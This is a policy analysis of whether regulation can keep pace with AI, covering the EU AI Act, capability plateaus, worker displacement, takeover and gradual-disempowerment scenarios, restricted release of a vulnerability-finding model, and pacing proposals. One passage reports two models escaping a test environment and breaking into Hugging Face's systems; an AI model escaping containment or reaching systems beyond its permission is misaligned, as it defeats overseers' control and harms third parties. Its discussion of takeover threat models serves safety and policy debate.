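A law can also require regulators to revisit it on a schedule. The AI Act requires the Commission to review its list of banned practices every year, and in 2026 legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They acted quickly after a scandal over such images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The scandal broke around the start of the year, legislators reached a deal in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

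The review clause probably contributed only a little to the ban. Legislators cited the clause in the recitals, but the ban was not among the main changes the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Legislators could add it quickly because a bill to amend the Act was already before them and the harm was easy to recognise. A scheduled review of a less visible problem might produce only a report.

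Regulatory sandboxes let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, so both can learn before the product is widely available. The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have an AI sandbox by August 2026. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the EU's diplomatic website about the national governments' final vote, gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027. This is a one-year delay to a measure meant to help regulators keep up, though some countries, including Lithuania, have begun pilots.

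The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This suggests that supervision reassured investors, but it does not show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules, the results that matter most for the pacing problem.

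### Technical staff inside government

All these designs depend on officials who understand the technology. In early 2025 the German MEP Axel Voss wrote that the Commission's AI Office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of them working to implement the Act. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had more than 150.

The AI Office has grown since then. In June 2026 the Commission said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit at 36. The difference may come from the date or from who counts as a member. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit responsible for regulation and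 compliance had 71 people between them, and about 40 more posts should become available in 2027, which would bring the total to around 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Funding posts does not guarantee that the right people will fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had attracted strong researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. But it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's job had closed.

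The EU's AI Office has at least begun to use its powers. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is too early to tell whether any of this has made models safer.

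Britain built its expertise without first passing a law. By the end of 2024, its institute and its American counterpart had tested versions of Claude and o1 before their release. But the developers had agreed to this voluntarily, and the institute could not have forced them to give access or delay a release. The EU has those powers but started with fewer specialists to use them. A government needs both specialists and legal powers to keep up, and Britain's experience suggests it can hire the specialists while still deciding what the law should be.

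### When slow regulation is right

The AI Act's slow passage had at least one benefit. If the EU had adopted the 2021 draft within 18 months, it would have had a new AI law with no specific duties for general-purpose models just as ChatGPT appeared. Legislators would have had to start amending it almost immediately.

Early rules can also be expensive for what they achieve. From February 2025, the Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission later estimated that ending this obligation would save businesses €222.75 million a year, just over half the expected savings from its whole package of changes. However, the Commission was itself proposing the change, and its estimate did not count the benefits of better-trained staff. The EU's data protection authorities opposed weakening the requirement, but legislators softened it in 2026, less than 18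 months after it took effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly for restraint. They think drastic measures based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. They want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and making society resilient to harms that nobody predicted.

The argument for waiting is strongest where mistakes are limited and people can correct them. A student who learns little from a poor AI tutor this term can have a better one next term. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps attackers break into hospital computers, especially if anyone can download it, because the developer cannot take back the copies. Even where waiting makes sense, it achieves little unless somebody uses the time to gather evidence and put the missing standards and authorities in place.

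Duties to report incidents are worth introducing early because they are fairly cheap and provide evidence for later rules. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Act already required developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until 2 August.

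## Does a plateau help society catch up?

Whether a plateau helps society catch up depends on how people use the time and how progress resumes. If frontier AI stopped improving for four years, regulators could finish their standards, schools could test their policies and firms could redesign their work. But people may waste that time, and progress may resume with a sudden jump. A simple model helps to separate these effects.

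### A model of the gap

The model is only an illustration, and its units are invented. Let G be the gap between what frontier AI can do and what society has absorbed. Suppose people close the gap continuously at a rate of 50% a year, so that if AI stopped improving, 61% of the gap would remain after one year and 14% after four. Then

change in G per year = growth of the frontier − 0.5 × G

If the frontier rises steadily by 2.5 units a year, the gap settles at 5 units, because at that point people absorb 2.5 units a year. If the frontier instead stands still for four years at a time and then jumps by 10 units, its average pace is the same, but the gap rises to about 11.6 after each jump and shrinks to about 1.6 before the next. The gap is above 5 for 20 months of each four-year cycle and below 5 for 28 months, and its average is still 5.

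In this model, the average gap equals the average pace of the frontier divided by the rate at which people close the gap. If progress comes in stages at the same average pace, the peak gap changes but the average does not. A plateau that no later jump makes up for does narrow the gap, but only temporarily. If steady growth stops for four years and then resumes at its old pace, the gap falls from 5 to 0.7 during the pause and rises to 4.4 in the four years after it.

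Jumps are worse than steady growth if harm rises more than proportionally to the gap. For example, if harm grows with the square of the gap, it averages 25 with steady growth and 33 with jumps. If harm occurs only when the gap exceeds 8, steady growth never causes any, while jumps cause harm for about nine months in every four years.

The average gap can also change if people adapt differently, or if the jumps get bigger.

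| Assumption | Average gap with steady growth | Average gap with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| People close the gap at 50% a year | 5 | 5 |
| They manage 50% while AI stands still, but only 25% while it is changing | 10 | 5 |
| They can absorb at most 3 units a year, however large the gap | 0 | 4.2 |
| They relax during plateaus and close the gap at only 25% a year | 5 | 10 |
| Each jump is 14 units, because resources built up beforehand | 5 | 7 |

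The second row represents the argument that a plateau gives society breathing space. The third could describe a standards body with a fixed number of experts, which can handle a steady flow of work but not four years' worth at once. The last two rows represent the main worries about plateaus.

### The case for breathing space

Some kinds of adaptation are worthwhile only if the technology stays the same for a while. The firm in the J-curve example would have made a profit if new models had not made its redesign obsolete so soon. Evidence also stays useful for longer during a plateau. If a good trial of AI in schools takes two years, a four-year plateau would leave two years in which the results applied to the models students were using.

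The flat year after GPT-4 is the only recent example of what governments do during a plateau. They did a lot. President Biden issued an order on AI, and the EU reached a deal on the AI Act. But the next president revoked the order, and the Act's technical standards were still unfinished in 2026. A year was long enough to agree on rules but not to put them into practice. Governments were reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4 rather than taking advantage of a plateau, and few people knew at the time that the best models had stopped improving.

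### Leicht's case against it

In August 2024, Leicht argued that plateaus are a dangerous time for safety policy. When there are few new harms or breakthroughs, politicians lose interest in regulation, while industry presses them to remove safeguards so that progress can resume. Politicians may also distrust later warnings from people who seem to have been wrong about fast-growing risks, a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect.

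During a plateau, a resource overhang can build up while adoption continues. The first language models had many faults, but these did little damage because hardly anyone depended on the models. After a plateau, AI models would already be connected to other software and the public would already trust them, so a new generation could reach hospitals and banks before anyone had found its weaknesses.

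The new generation may also fail in new ways, so safety methods developed for one kind of AI may not work on the next. Leicht points out that with deep learning, AI systems' decisions became much harder to inspect than those of simple algorithms, but some older fears about systems that single-mindedly maximise a goal became less relevant.

### What later events bear out

Of these points, the one about warnings has the most support from events. Two days after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He added that the situation could change. Slower progress was only part of his argument. Fortune (2025) explains that he also pointed to close competition among several companies, where he thought pessimists had expected one leading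 model to take off by itself.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) "effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* objects that such claims refute only predictions that AGI would arrive very soon, yet people use them to make policy as if AGI were certain to be decades away. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would adopt the view that progress had slowed and treat preparation as less urgent, although progress was still rapid.

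It is harder to show that this complacency changed any laws. The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation since January 2025, well before GPT-5. California enacted its frontier AI law less than two months after the model's release. The EU proposed that November to delay its rules for high-risk AI, mostly because the supporting standards were late. By the end of 2026, Britain's prime minister was calling for a worldwide agreement to keep humans in control of AI.

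Complacency seems to depend more on what people believe about progress than on progress itself. Governments were busy with AI policy in 2023, when frontier capabilities were flat, and officials declared the warnings refuted in August 2025, when progress was on trend. A short plateau that nobody notices may therefore do little political damage, but people would probably notice one that lasted for years.

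The evidence for a resource overhang is weak. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose quickly after the flat year, but over the 18 months from GPT-4 to o1-mini it rose by nearly 7 points a year, close to the usual pace for non-reasoning models. The jump therefore seems to have made up for lost time, as in the first row of the table, without an extra gain from stored-up resources. Progress was twice as fast afterwards. Chips bought in 2023 may have contributed, but reasoning training could also explain the faster pace.

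The faster spread of new models is easier to see. Developers who already used Anthropic's models moved quickly to new versions, and GPT-5 brought reasoning models to many ChatGPT users who had rarely chosen them. Leicht was right that established products can bring a new kind of model to many people at once, but nobody has yet shown that early faults do more damage as a result.

### Workers can stay behind after a shock ends

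Workers can keep losing jobs during a plateau because firms continue to adopt existing models. A firm that learns to use an AI system in place of some of its staff has caught up with the technology, but those workers now have to adapt to losing their jobs.

Chinese exports to the United States are a useful precedent because they surged in the 1990s and 2000s, then plateaued in about 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* finds that the areas most exposed to these imports still had lower employment and lower income per head in 2019. Import competition had cut the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total fall in that share. 86% of this loss showed up as a lower overall employment rate, which means that, on balance, hardly any of the people affected found other work.

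Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, used individual employment records to find out who had recovered. They compared local labour markets that differed by one standard deviation in exposure to Chinese imports. By 2019 the more exposed places had gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. But young adults and immigrants in their first American jobs took most of the new positions, many of them in low-paying industries such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The growth in those jobs was about ten times the number of former factory workers who moved into them.

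The factory workers themselves did worse. By 2010 their employment rate had fallen almost one percentage point more than that of factory workers in less exposed places. Most of this gap had closed by 2019, but the pay gap had not. Workers who had started in the bottom or middle third of earnings were less likely to move up to a well-paid job, while those in the top third had almost caught up. Autor and colleagues write that these workers "age in place". They became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave the struggling areas.

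AI may affect different people than the China shock did. It threatens office work, which is less concentrated in a few towns than manufacturing was, and its clearest effect so far is on people aged 22 to 25. The China shock is somewhat reassuring for them. Most of the manufacturing jobs that disappeared were ones young people would otherwise have entered, and about as many young people found work in other high-paying industries instead. Young people can do the same now only if other high-paying industries are hiring, which is less certain if AI spreads through most kinds of office work at once.

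### How slow should adoption be?

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) ask whether governments should slow such shocks down. Their model divides the economy into "islands", each representing a kind of job. On some islands, a new technology does the work more and more cheaply, which pushes down wages. Workers leave these islands at a constant rate as they find other jobs or learn new skills. In the long run everyone gains, but some people are much poorer for years.

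Based on American wage data, an estimated 2.7% of workers a year moved out of the routine jobs that automation had disrupted, and only 1.8% a year moved out of work disrupted by Chinese imports. The model adds another 2% a year for retiring workers, whose successors start in undisrupted jobs. At these rates, about 17% of the workers in disrupted routine jobs would leave or retire during a four-year plateau.

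This is far below the 50% a year in the illustration. If people there closed the gap at 4.7% a year, it would average 53 units instead of 5, and even with the jumps it would stay between 48 and 58. For people who adapt this slowly, the gap depends on the average pace of progress over decades and hardly at all on whether progress comes in stages.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a government should temporarily tax the new technology. For routine jobs, the best tax would have been about 7.5 to 10% between 1985 and 1995, falling afterwards. This tax would have raised the welfare of disrupted workers by the equivalent of 2 to 4% of their consumption and lowered that of other workers by 1 to 2%. If workers can save, the best policy is to hold the technology back entirely for about five years so that they can build up savings and start moving to other jobs.

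A plateau does not give people the same chance, because nobody announces in advance when it will end. A small tax on a technology also discourages uses that were barely worthwhile and raises money, whereas slower improvement in the technology makes every user worse off and raises none. When Lehr and Restrepo made automation improve half as fast, without a tax, total welfare fell by 0.42%, even though disrupted workers had more time to adjust. With Chinese imports, it fell by 0.05%. Slower progress can raise welfare in their model under other assumptions, but not with the values they estimated.

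There are practical objections to slowing adoption. In 1990 Colombia planned to cut its tariffs gradually, but the government worried that firms would not believe in the reform and that opponents would block it halfway, so it made the cuts in two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place in 2000. The government's speed would have been justified only if workers changed jobs at a rate of 20% a year, and the estimated rate was 3%. But that calculation leaves out the risk that a slower reform would never have been finished.

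The case for slower adoption rests on efficiency as well as sympathy for those who lose out. Beraja and Zorzi (2023) find that firms automate too fast even by the standards of a government that cares only about efficiency, because firms don't take into account that displaced workers need money most in the early years.

In both of these models, displaced workers can move to work that is safe from disruption. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, wages rise on the undisrupted islands. If AI disrupted those islands too, a worker could spend years retraining and then be displaced again.

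### Learning about harms before adopting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a different reason to go slowly, which is that people may be unable to give up a technology that turns out to be harmful. They give the example of schools, which might not be able to stop using language models even if it became clear that students were learning less.

In their model, society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely, so the estimated probability μ falls over time:

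change in μ per year = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Here λ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, if there is going to be one. Each sector of the economy should adopt the technology once

yearly gain from adopting > μ × λ × η × L

where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back after a disaster and L is what it would lose by being stuck. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first. Firms left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they may adopt in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable.

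Acemoglu and Lensman calculated how quickly society should adopt a new technology, assuming a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it happens and a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower for the better technology because it can also do more harm, and because a society that will be very rich later loses relatively little by waiting.

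The last result is sensitive to the discount and growth rates. Future losses are discounted at 4% a year, and the faster technology grows at 3.8%, so damage far in the future counts almost as much as damage today. In the most dangerous sector, L starts at about 336 times a year's output for the slower technology and 2,050 times for the faster one. With a discount rate of 5%, the figures would be 200 and 367, a much smaller gap. The result reverses in sectors where the technology would be worth using even after a disaster, because faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner.

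In this model, society would learn little from a plateau. With these values, four quiet years lower the probability of disaster from 20% to 17%, and lowering it to 8% takes about 20 years. Even that may be optimistic for AI, because the model assumes a single technology that keeps improving, so past safety is evidence of future safety. If a new method ends the plateau, the safety record from the plateau covers only the old method.

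Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns at the same rate however few people use the technology. They acknowledge that early use could teach people how to use it safely, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. Faster adoption could also be best if governments can prevent misuse, they note. The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore not a timetable for AI. The conclusion that sectors able to reverse a mistake should adopt the technology first is more likely to hold.

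These models imply that society should adopt a technology more slowly while it continues to improve. A plateau is roughly the opposite, because adoption continues while the technology's progress slows.

### Does a slow path only delay the danger?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the speed of progress makes little difference in the end. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page on the book's companion site, says their predictions are about endpoints rather than pathways. AI might become truly dangerous within six months, or the field might stall for six years until someone has a crucial insight, which might take another six years to mature. Either way, they expect AI to keep improving in the long run, and people can't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up. More and more power would pass to AI systems until some group of them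 could seize the planet's resources.

The gap model assumes that people can adapt to any capability if they have enough time. It leaves out the possibility that nobody can oversee AI beyond some level of capability. If such a level exists, a plateau below it only delays AI in crossing it.

Changing the date could still matter a great deal. According to the site, the outcome depends on whether any of the AI systems that reach that position care deeply about people. Twelve more years of research might make that more likely, but only if researchers make progress and their methods work on whatever systems end the plateau. A delay also gives governments more time to agree not to build such systems. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the endpoint, a plateau has some value, though it comes from safety research and agreements rather than from people getting used to AI.

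Their premise is also in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI much as they have with earlier technologies, and if so, there may be no single point of no return. The two sides disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do, and knowing how quickly it arrives can't resolve that disagreement.

### Could smooth absorption erode human control?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise without a jump in capability or AI systems that plot to take power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, labour earns about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

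If AI did most of the work, that dependence would weaken. A state that taxed the profits of AI companies rather than people's wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insisted on careful human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Each change would make the next harder to resist, because companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. GDP might rise throughout, so the economy could appear to thrive while people lost influence over it.

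On this view, closing the gap is not always a success. Suppose a welfare office lets AI make all its decisions, the decisions are quick and mostly correct, and after ten years nobody on the staff could make them unaided. The office would do very well on most measures of adoption and productivity, but it could no longer function without AI or easily tell when the AI was wrong.

A plateau might make people rely more on AI, because models that stay the same for years become familiar and people hand more work to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they believe AI will soon replace those skills. If people spend a plateau expecting the next jump, they may train less during it, even though stable technology ought to make it the best time to learn.

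*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and the computers, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The likelier result is that a few owners and officials end up with nearly all the power. The notes give a rough guess that all humans losing power, while AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. They also argue that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be an improvement, since people often decide badly.

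For most people, this is only a limited comfort, because they would lose their influence in either case. The more relevant reply in the notes is that a gradual problem gives people a chance to understand it and respond as it develops, perhaps with help from AI, whereas a sudden takeover might not. This is a real advantage, but it depends on somebody keeping watch and being able to act, and Leicht expects attention to fade during a plateau. Some steps may also be hard to undo by the time the problem is clear, as Acemoglu and Lensman warn.

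Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises gradual scenarios for a different reason. In them, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that this is implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The expectation of very powerful AI could also set off major social conflict before such AI exists, just as customers who believe a bank is about to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money.

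There are already signs of resistance, such as the American votes against AI data centres in November 2026. But opposition doesn't always address the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. A town that votes against a data centre may slow the growth of compute slightly while its council keeps handing decisions to existing models.

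## How can the time before a capability spreads be used or lengthened?

Existing capabilities keep spreading during a plateau at the frontier. In the year after GPT-4, for example, the frontier was flat, but openly downloadable models closed about half the gap to it. If a capability is dangerous, society has only until it spreads to prepare, even during a plateau.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but the necessary models are not yet widely available. She is mainly concerned with AI that could help people hack vital infrastructure or make biological weapons.

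### Why restrictions only buy time

Developers spend more on each new leading model, but reaching a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

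Costs may now be falling faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as tripling compute each year, and that chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. If so, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 4.5 a year. The cost of compute for a frontier training run, however, has grown by a factor of 2.8 a year. The table applies these rates to an imaginary capability that first costs $1 billion.

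| Years after the capability appears | Cost of matching it | Cost of the newest frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $220 million | $2.8 billion |
| 2 | $49 million | $7.8 billion |
| 3 | $11 million | $22 billion |

A government can monitor the few companies that can spend $1 billion on a model, but monitoring everyone who can spend $11 million is much harder, and the price keeps falling. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually, anyone with enough land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

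Toner was replying to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, protecting models from theft and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that such measures can gain time, but thinks that using them to contain a capability permanently would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. Rules for the newest and most expensive models are easier to enforce because few companies can afford to train them.

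### When the buffer starts and ends

The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. By this standard, the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had started when Toner wrote, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

Society can gain more time to prepare before a capability spreads. Preparation can start earlier with better forecasts and with trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous work. Companies can also delay the spread by keeping their best models private for a while.

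Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. A new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or power and water companies might be unable to improve their security in time. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, Toner doubts that society would cope. The argument also applies only to people misusing AI, because society has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than people.

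### Avoiding harm, defending against it and repairing it

Bernardi and colleagues ask how society could plan for an AI capability that will spread, and reduce the resulting harm. They describe three kinds of response. Avoidance makes people less able or less willing to use AI harmfully, defence makes attempts at harmful use less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when an attempt succeeds.

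Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. As a defence, it can let only a few people open secret files and train staff to recognise such emails. As a remedy, which works even after the theft, it can keep some misleading documents on its servers so that a buyer of the stolen files can't fully rely on them.

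One of the paper's main cases is a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

| Intervention | What it is meant to limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attackers' use of AI against infrastructure | International justice agreements, better detection of intrusions |
| Defence | Damage to systems and theft of data | AI-assisted cyber defence, networks for sharing information |
| Remedy | Deaths, economic losses and threats to national security | Backup systems, rapid repair plans, compensation |

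Bernardi and colleagues propose these measures but don't claim to have shown that they work. Some are probably more dependable than others. A justice agreement does little against attackers in a country that has not signed it. But if a water company can run its pumps by hand, it is safer whichever flaw the attackers exploit and whichever model found it. Backup systems may therefore be a good investment even when AI forecasts are poor.

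"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes adaptation as a cycle rather than a single programme, and defines resilience as society's capacity to carry out that cycle. This capacity depends partly on whether governments have enough technical staff.

### What Anthropic held back

Project Glasswing tested these ideas on a large scale. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure important software. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

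About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements. In October, Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that Anthropic had merged the project with another programme and created three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

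Anthropic also changed what it withheld. In April it kept an entire model from the public. According to mythos.one's *Project Glasswing*, six months after the launch the public could buy a frontier model, but Anthropic reserved a less restricted version of it, Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted defenders.

### How soon open models could catch up

Anthropic can control access only to its own models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and users can often remove its safeguards cheaply. According to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), past trends suggest that open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, that lag suggests open-weight models would match it in early December 2026.

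That date is a projection from past trends, not a test result. Testing whether an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview would require giving both models the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. A model can do well on short exercises with known answers and still struggle to find new flaws in a large program, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict access. An open-weight model could therefore reach a similar score some months before it was equally useful to an attacker.

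The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers to run, but this obstacle does not last long either. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. If Mythos Preview follows that pattern, its abilities could be available on a home computer in about 2028.

By Toner's definition, the buffer began well before Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon described a similar coalition of developers and leading software organisations in May 2025, 11 months before Anthropic launched Glasswing. If their proposal counts as a clear forecast and the buffer lasts until December 2026, defenders had about 19 months, and more than half of that time had passed when Glasswing began. Acting sooner on the forecast could have given defenders more time than restricting the model did.

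### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked what happened to them using Anthropic's public ledger. The table combines figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

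| | 8 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by Anthropic | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings on the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In those two months, Anthropic reported nearly 800 new findings for each additional fix on the ledger.

The true gap is probably smaller. Anthropic published the ledger in May and did not update it until around the beginning of September, so some fixes may be missing. A company that fixes a flaw in its private code may not report it publicly. Some findings were also wrong or unimportant. Curl's maintainers, who look after a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe real vulnerabilities, but they still had to spend time checking them.

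Even allowing for this, flaws are clearly being found faster than they are fixed. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that developers have to test each fix carefully because a bad one can break working systems. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. The organisations that use the software must then test the fix on their own systems and find a time to install it. AI has so far helped much more with finding flaws than with these later steps, just as it has helped programmers write code faster than companies can release it.

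There is little sign so far that attackers have benefited from the backlog. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. But most of the findings are still private, and an attacker with a similar model might discover the same flaws independently.

Ee and Kraprayoon propose a programme like the American government's effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. It would first choose which organisations to protect, giving priority to water, energy, transport and communications, and to software that many organisations depend on. It would then adapt AI models into tools for those organisations and send engineers to help install them. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems.

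They also warn against relying on restrictions alone. China kept Covid-19 largely under control for two years, but its vaccines were less effective than the Western mRNA vaccines and too few vulnerable old people took them. When China lifted its restrictions, many people died. Similarly, a hospital that does not use the buffer to repair its computers could be unprepared when attackers get better models.

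### What restricted access costs

Restrictions delay useful work as well as attacks. A model that finds flaws for a criminal might also help a small company secure its website, but small companies are unlikely to be among the first 50 partners. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that most of Anthropic's first partners were large American firms. Hospitals, ports and water companies often have older systems and fewer security staff, so they may need help more.

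Restricting access to a model also makes it harder for outsiders to check its developer's claims about how dangerous it is. A company could exaggerate the danger to advertise its product, or play it down to avoid regulation.

OpenAI's programme is broader than Glasswing. It offers a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.4 to qualifying defenders, with safeguards that depend on their level of access. Wider access helps more organisations, but it also gives attackers more chances to pose as defenders or steal a defender's account.

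Delaying a release also costs developers money. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), says they recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a two-month delay could remove a third of it. But this assumes competitors keep working at full speed. If every leading developer waited two months, each could still have six months of sales, only later. This is one reason companies might support a rule that applies to everyone but hesitate to restrict a model on their own.

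### Who would slow what?

Restricting a model gives defenders time to deal with a capability that already exists, and slowing frontier development would give them more time before the next one. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It argues that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

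Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which lets society choose a faster or slower rate of progress, from a pause, which stops progress and later restarts it, perhaps in worse conditions. Leicht argues that pacing could suit people who want rapid progress, because a sudden acceleration might frighten politicians into shutting down laboratories or taking control of the industry. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, also argues that slower AI progress would be smoother and therefore faster overall.

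In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes laws that would require safety tests and limit how quickly developers can use new models to build their successors. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, prefers a limit on computing power, described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests leaving more time between major releases. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would impose a moratorium on data centres and ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable safety laws, according to a summary quoted in a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*.

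| Proposal | Who would slow what | Possible check on compliance | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Developers would not use a new frontier model for AI research for 60 to 90 days | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Some research speed |
| Compute cap | Developers would use at most 15% of their compute to improve capabilities | Independent audits of computer logs | Earlier access to better models |
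| Safety gate | The government could block training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk | Tests by government agencies or licensed organisations | Benefits of any safe model blocked by mistake |
| Spaced releases | Developers would release major new models less often | Public release dates | Earlier public access to models that already exist |
| Data-centre moratorium | Companies would stop building data centres | Inspection of building sites | Computing power for customers as well as research |

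Rules on model releases are the easiest to check, but they may do the least to slow research. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its researchers have already been using it for six months. A release rule could therefore lead to the outcome Cotra fears, in which AI companies advance rapidly in private while the public sees little change.

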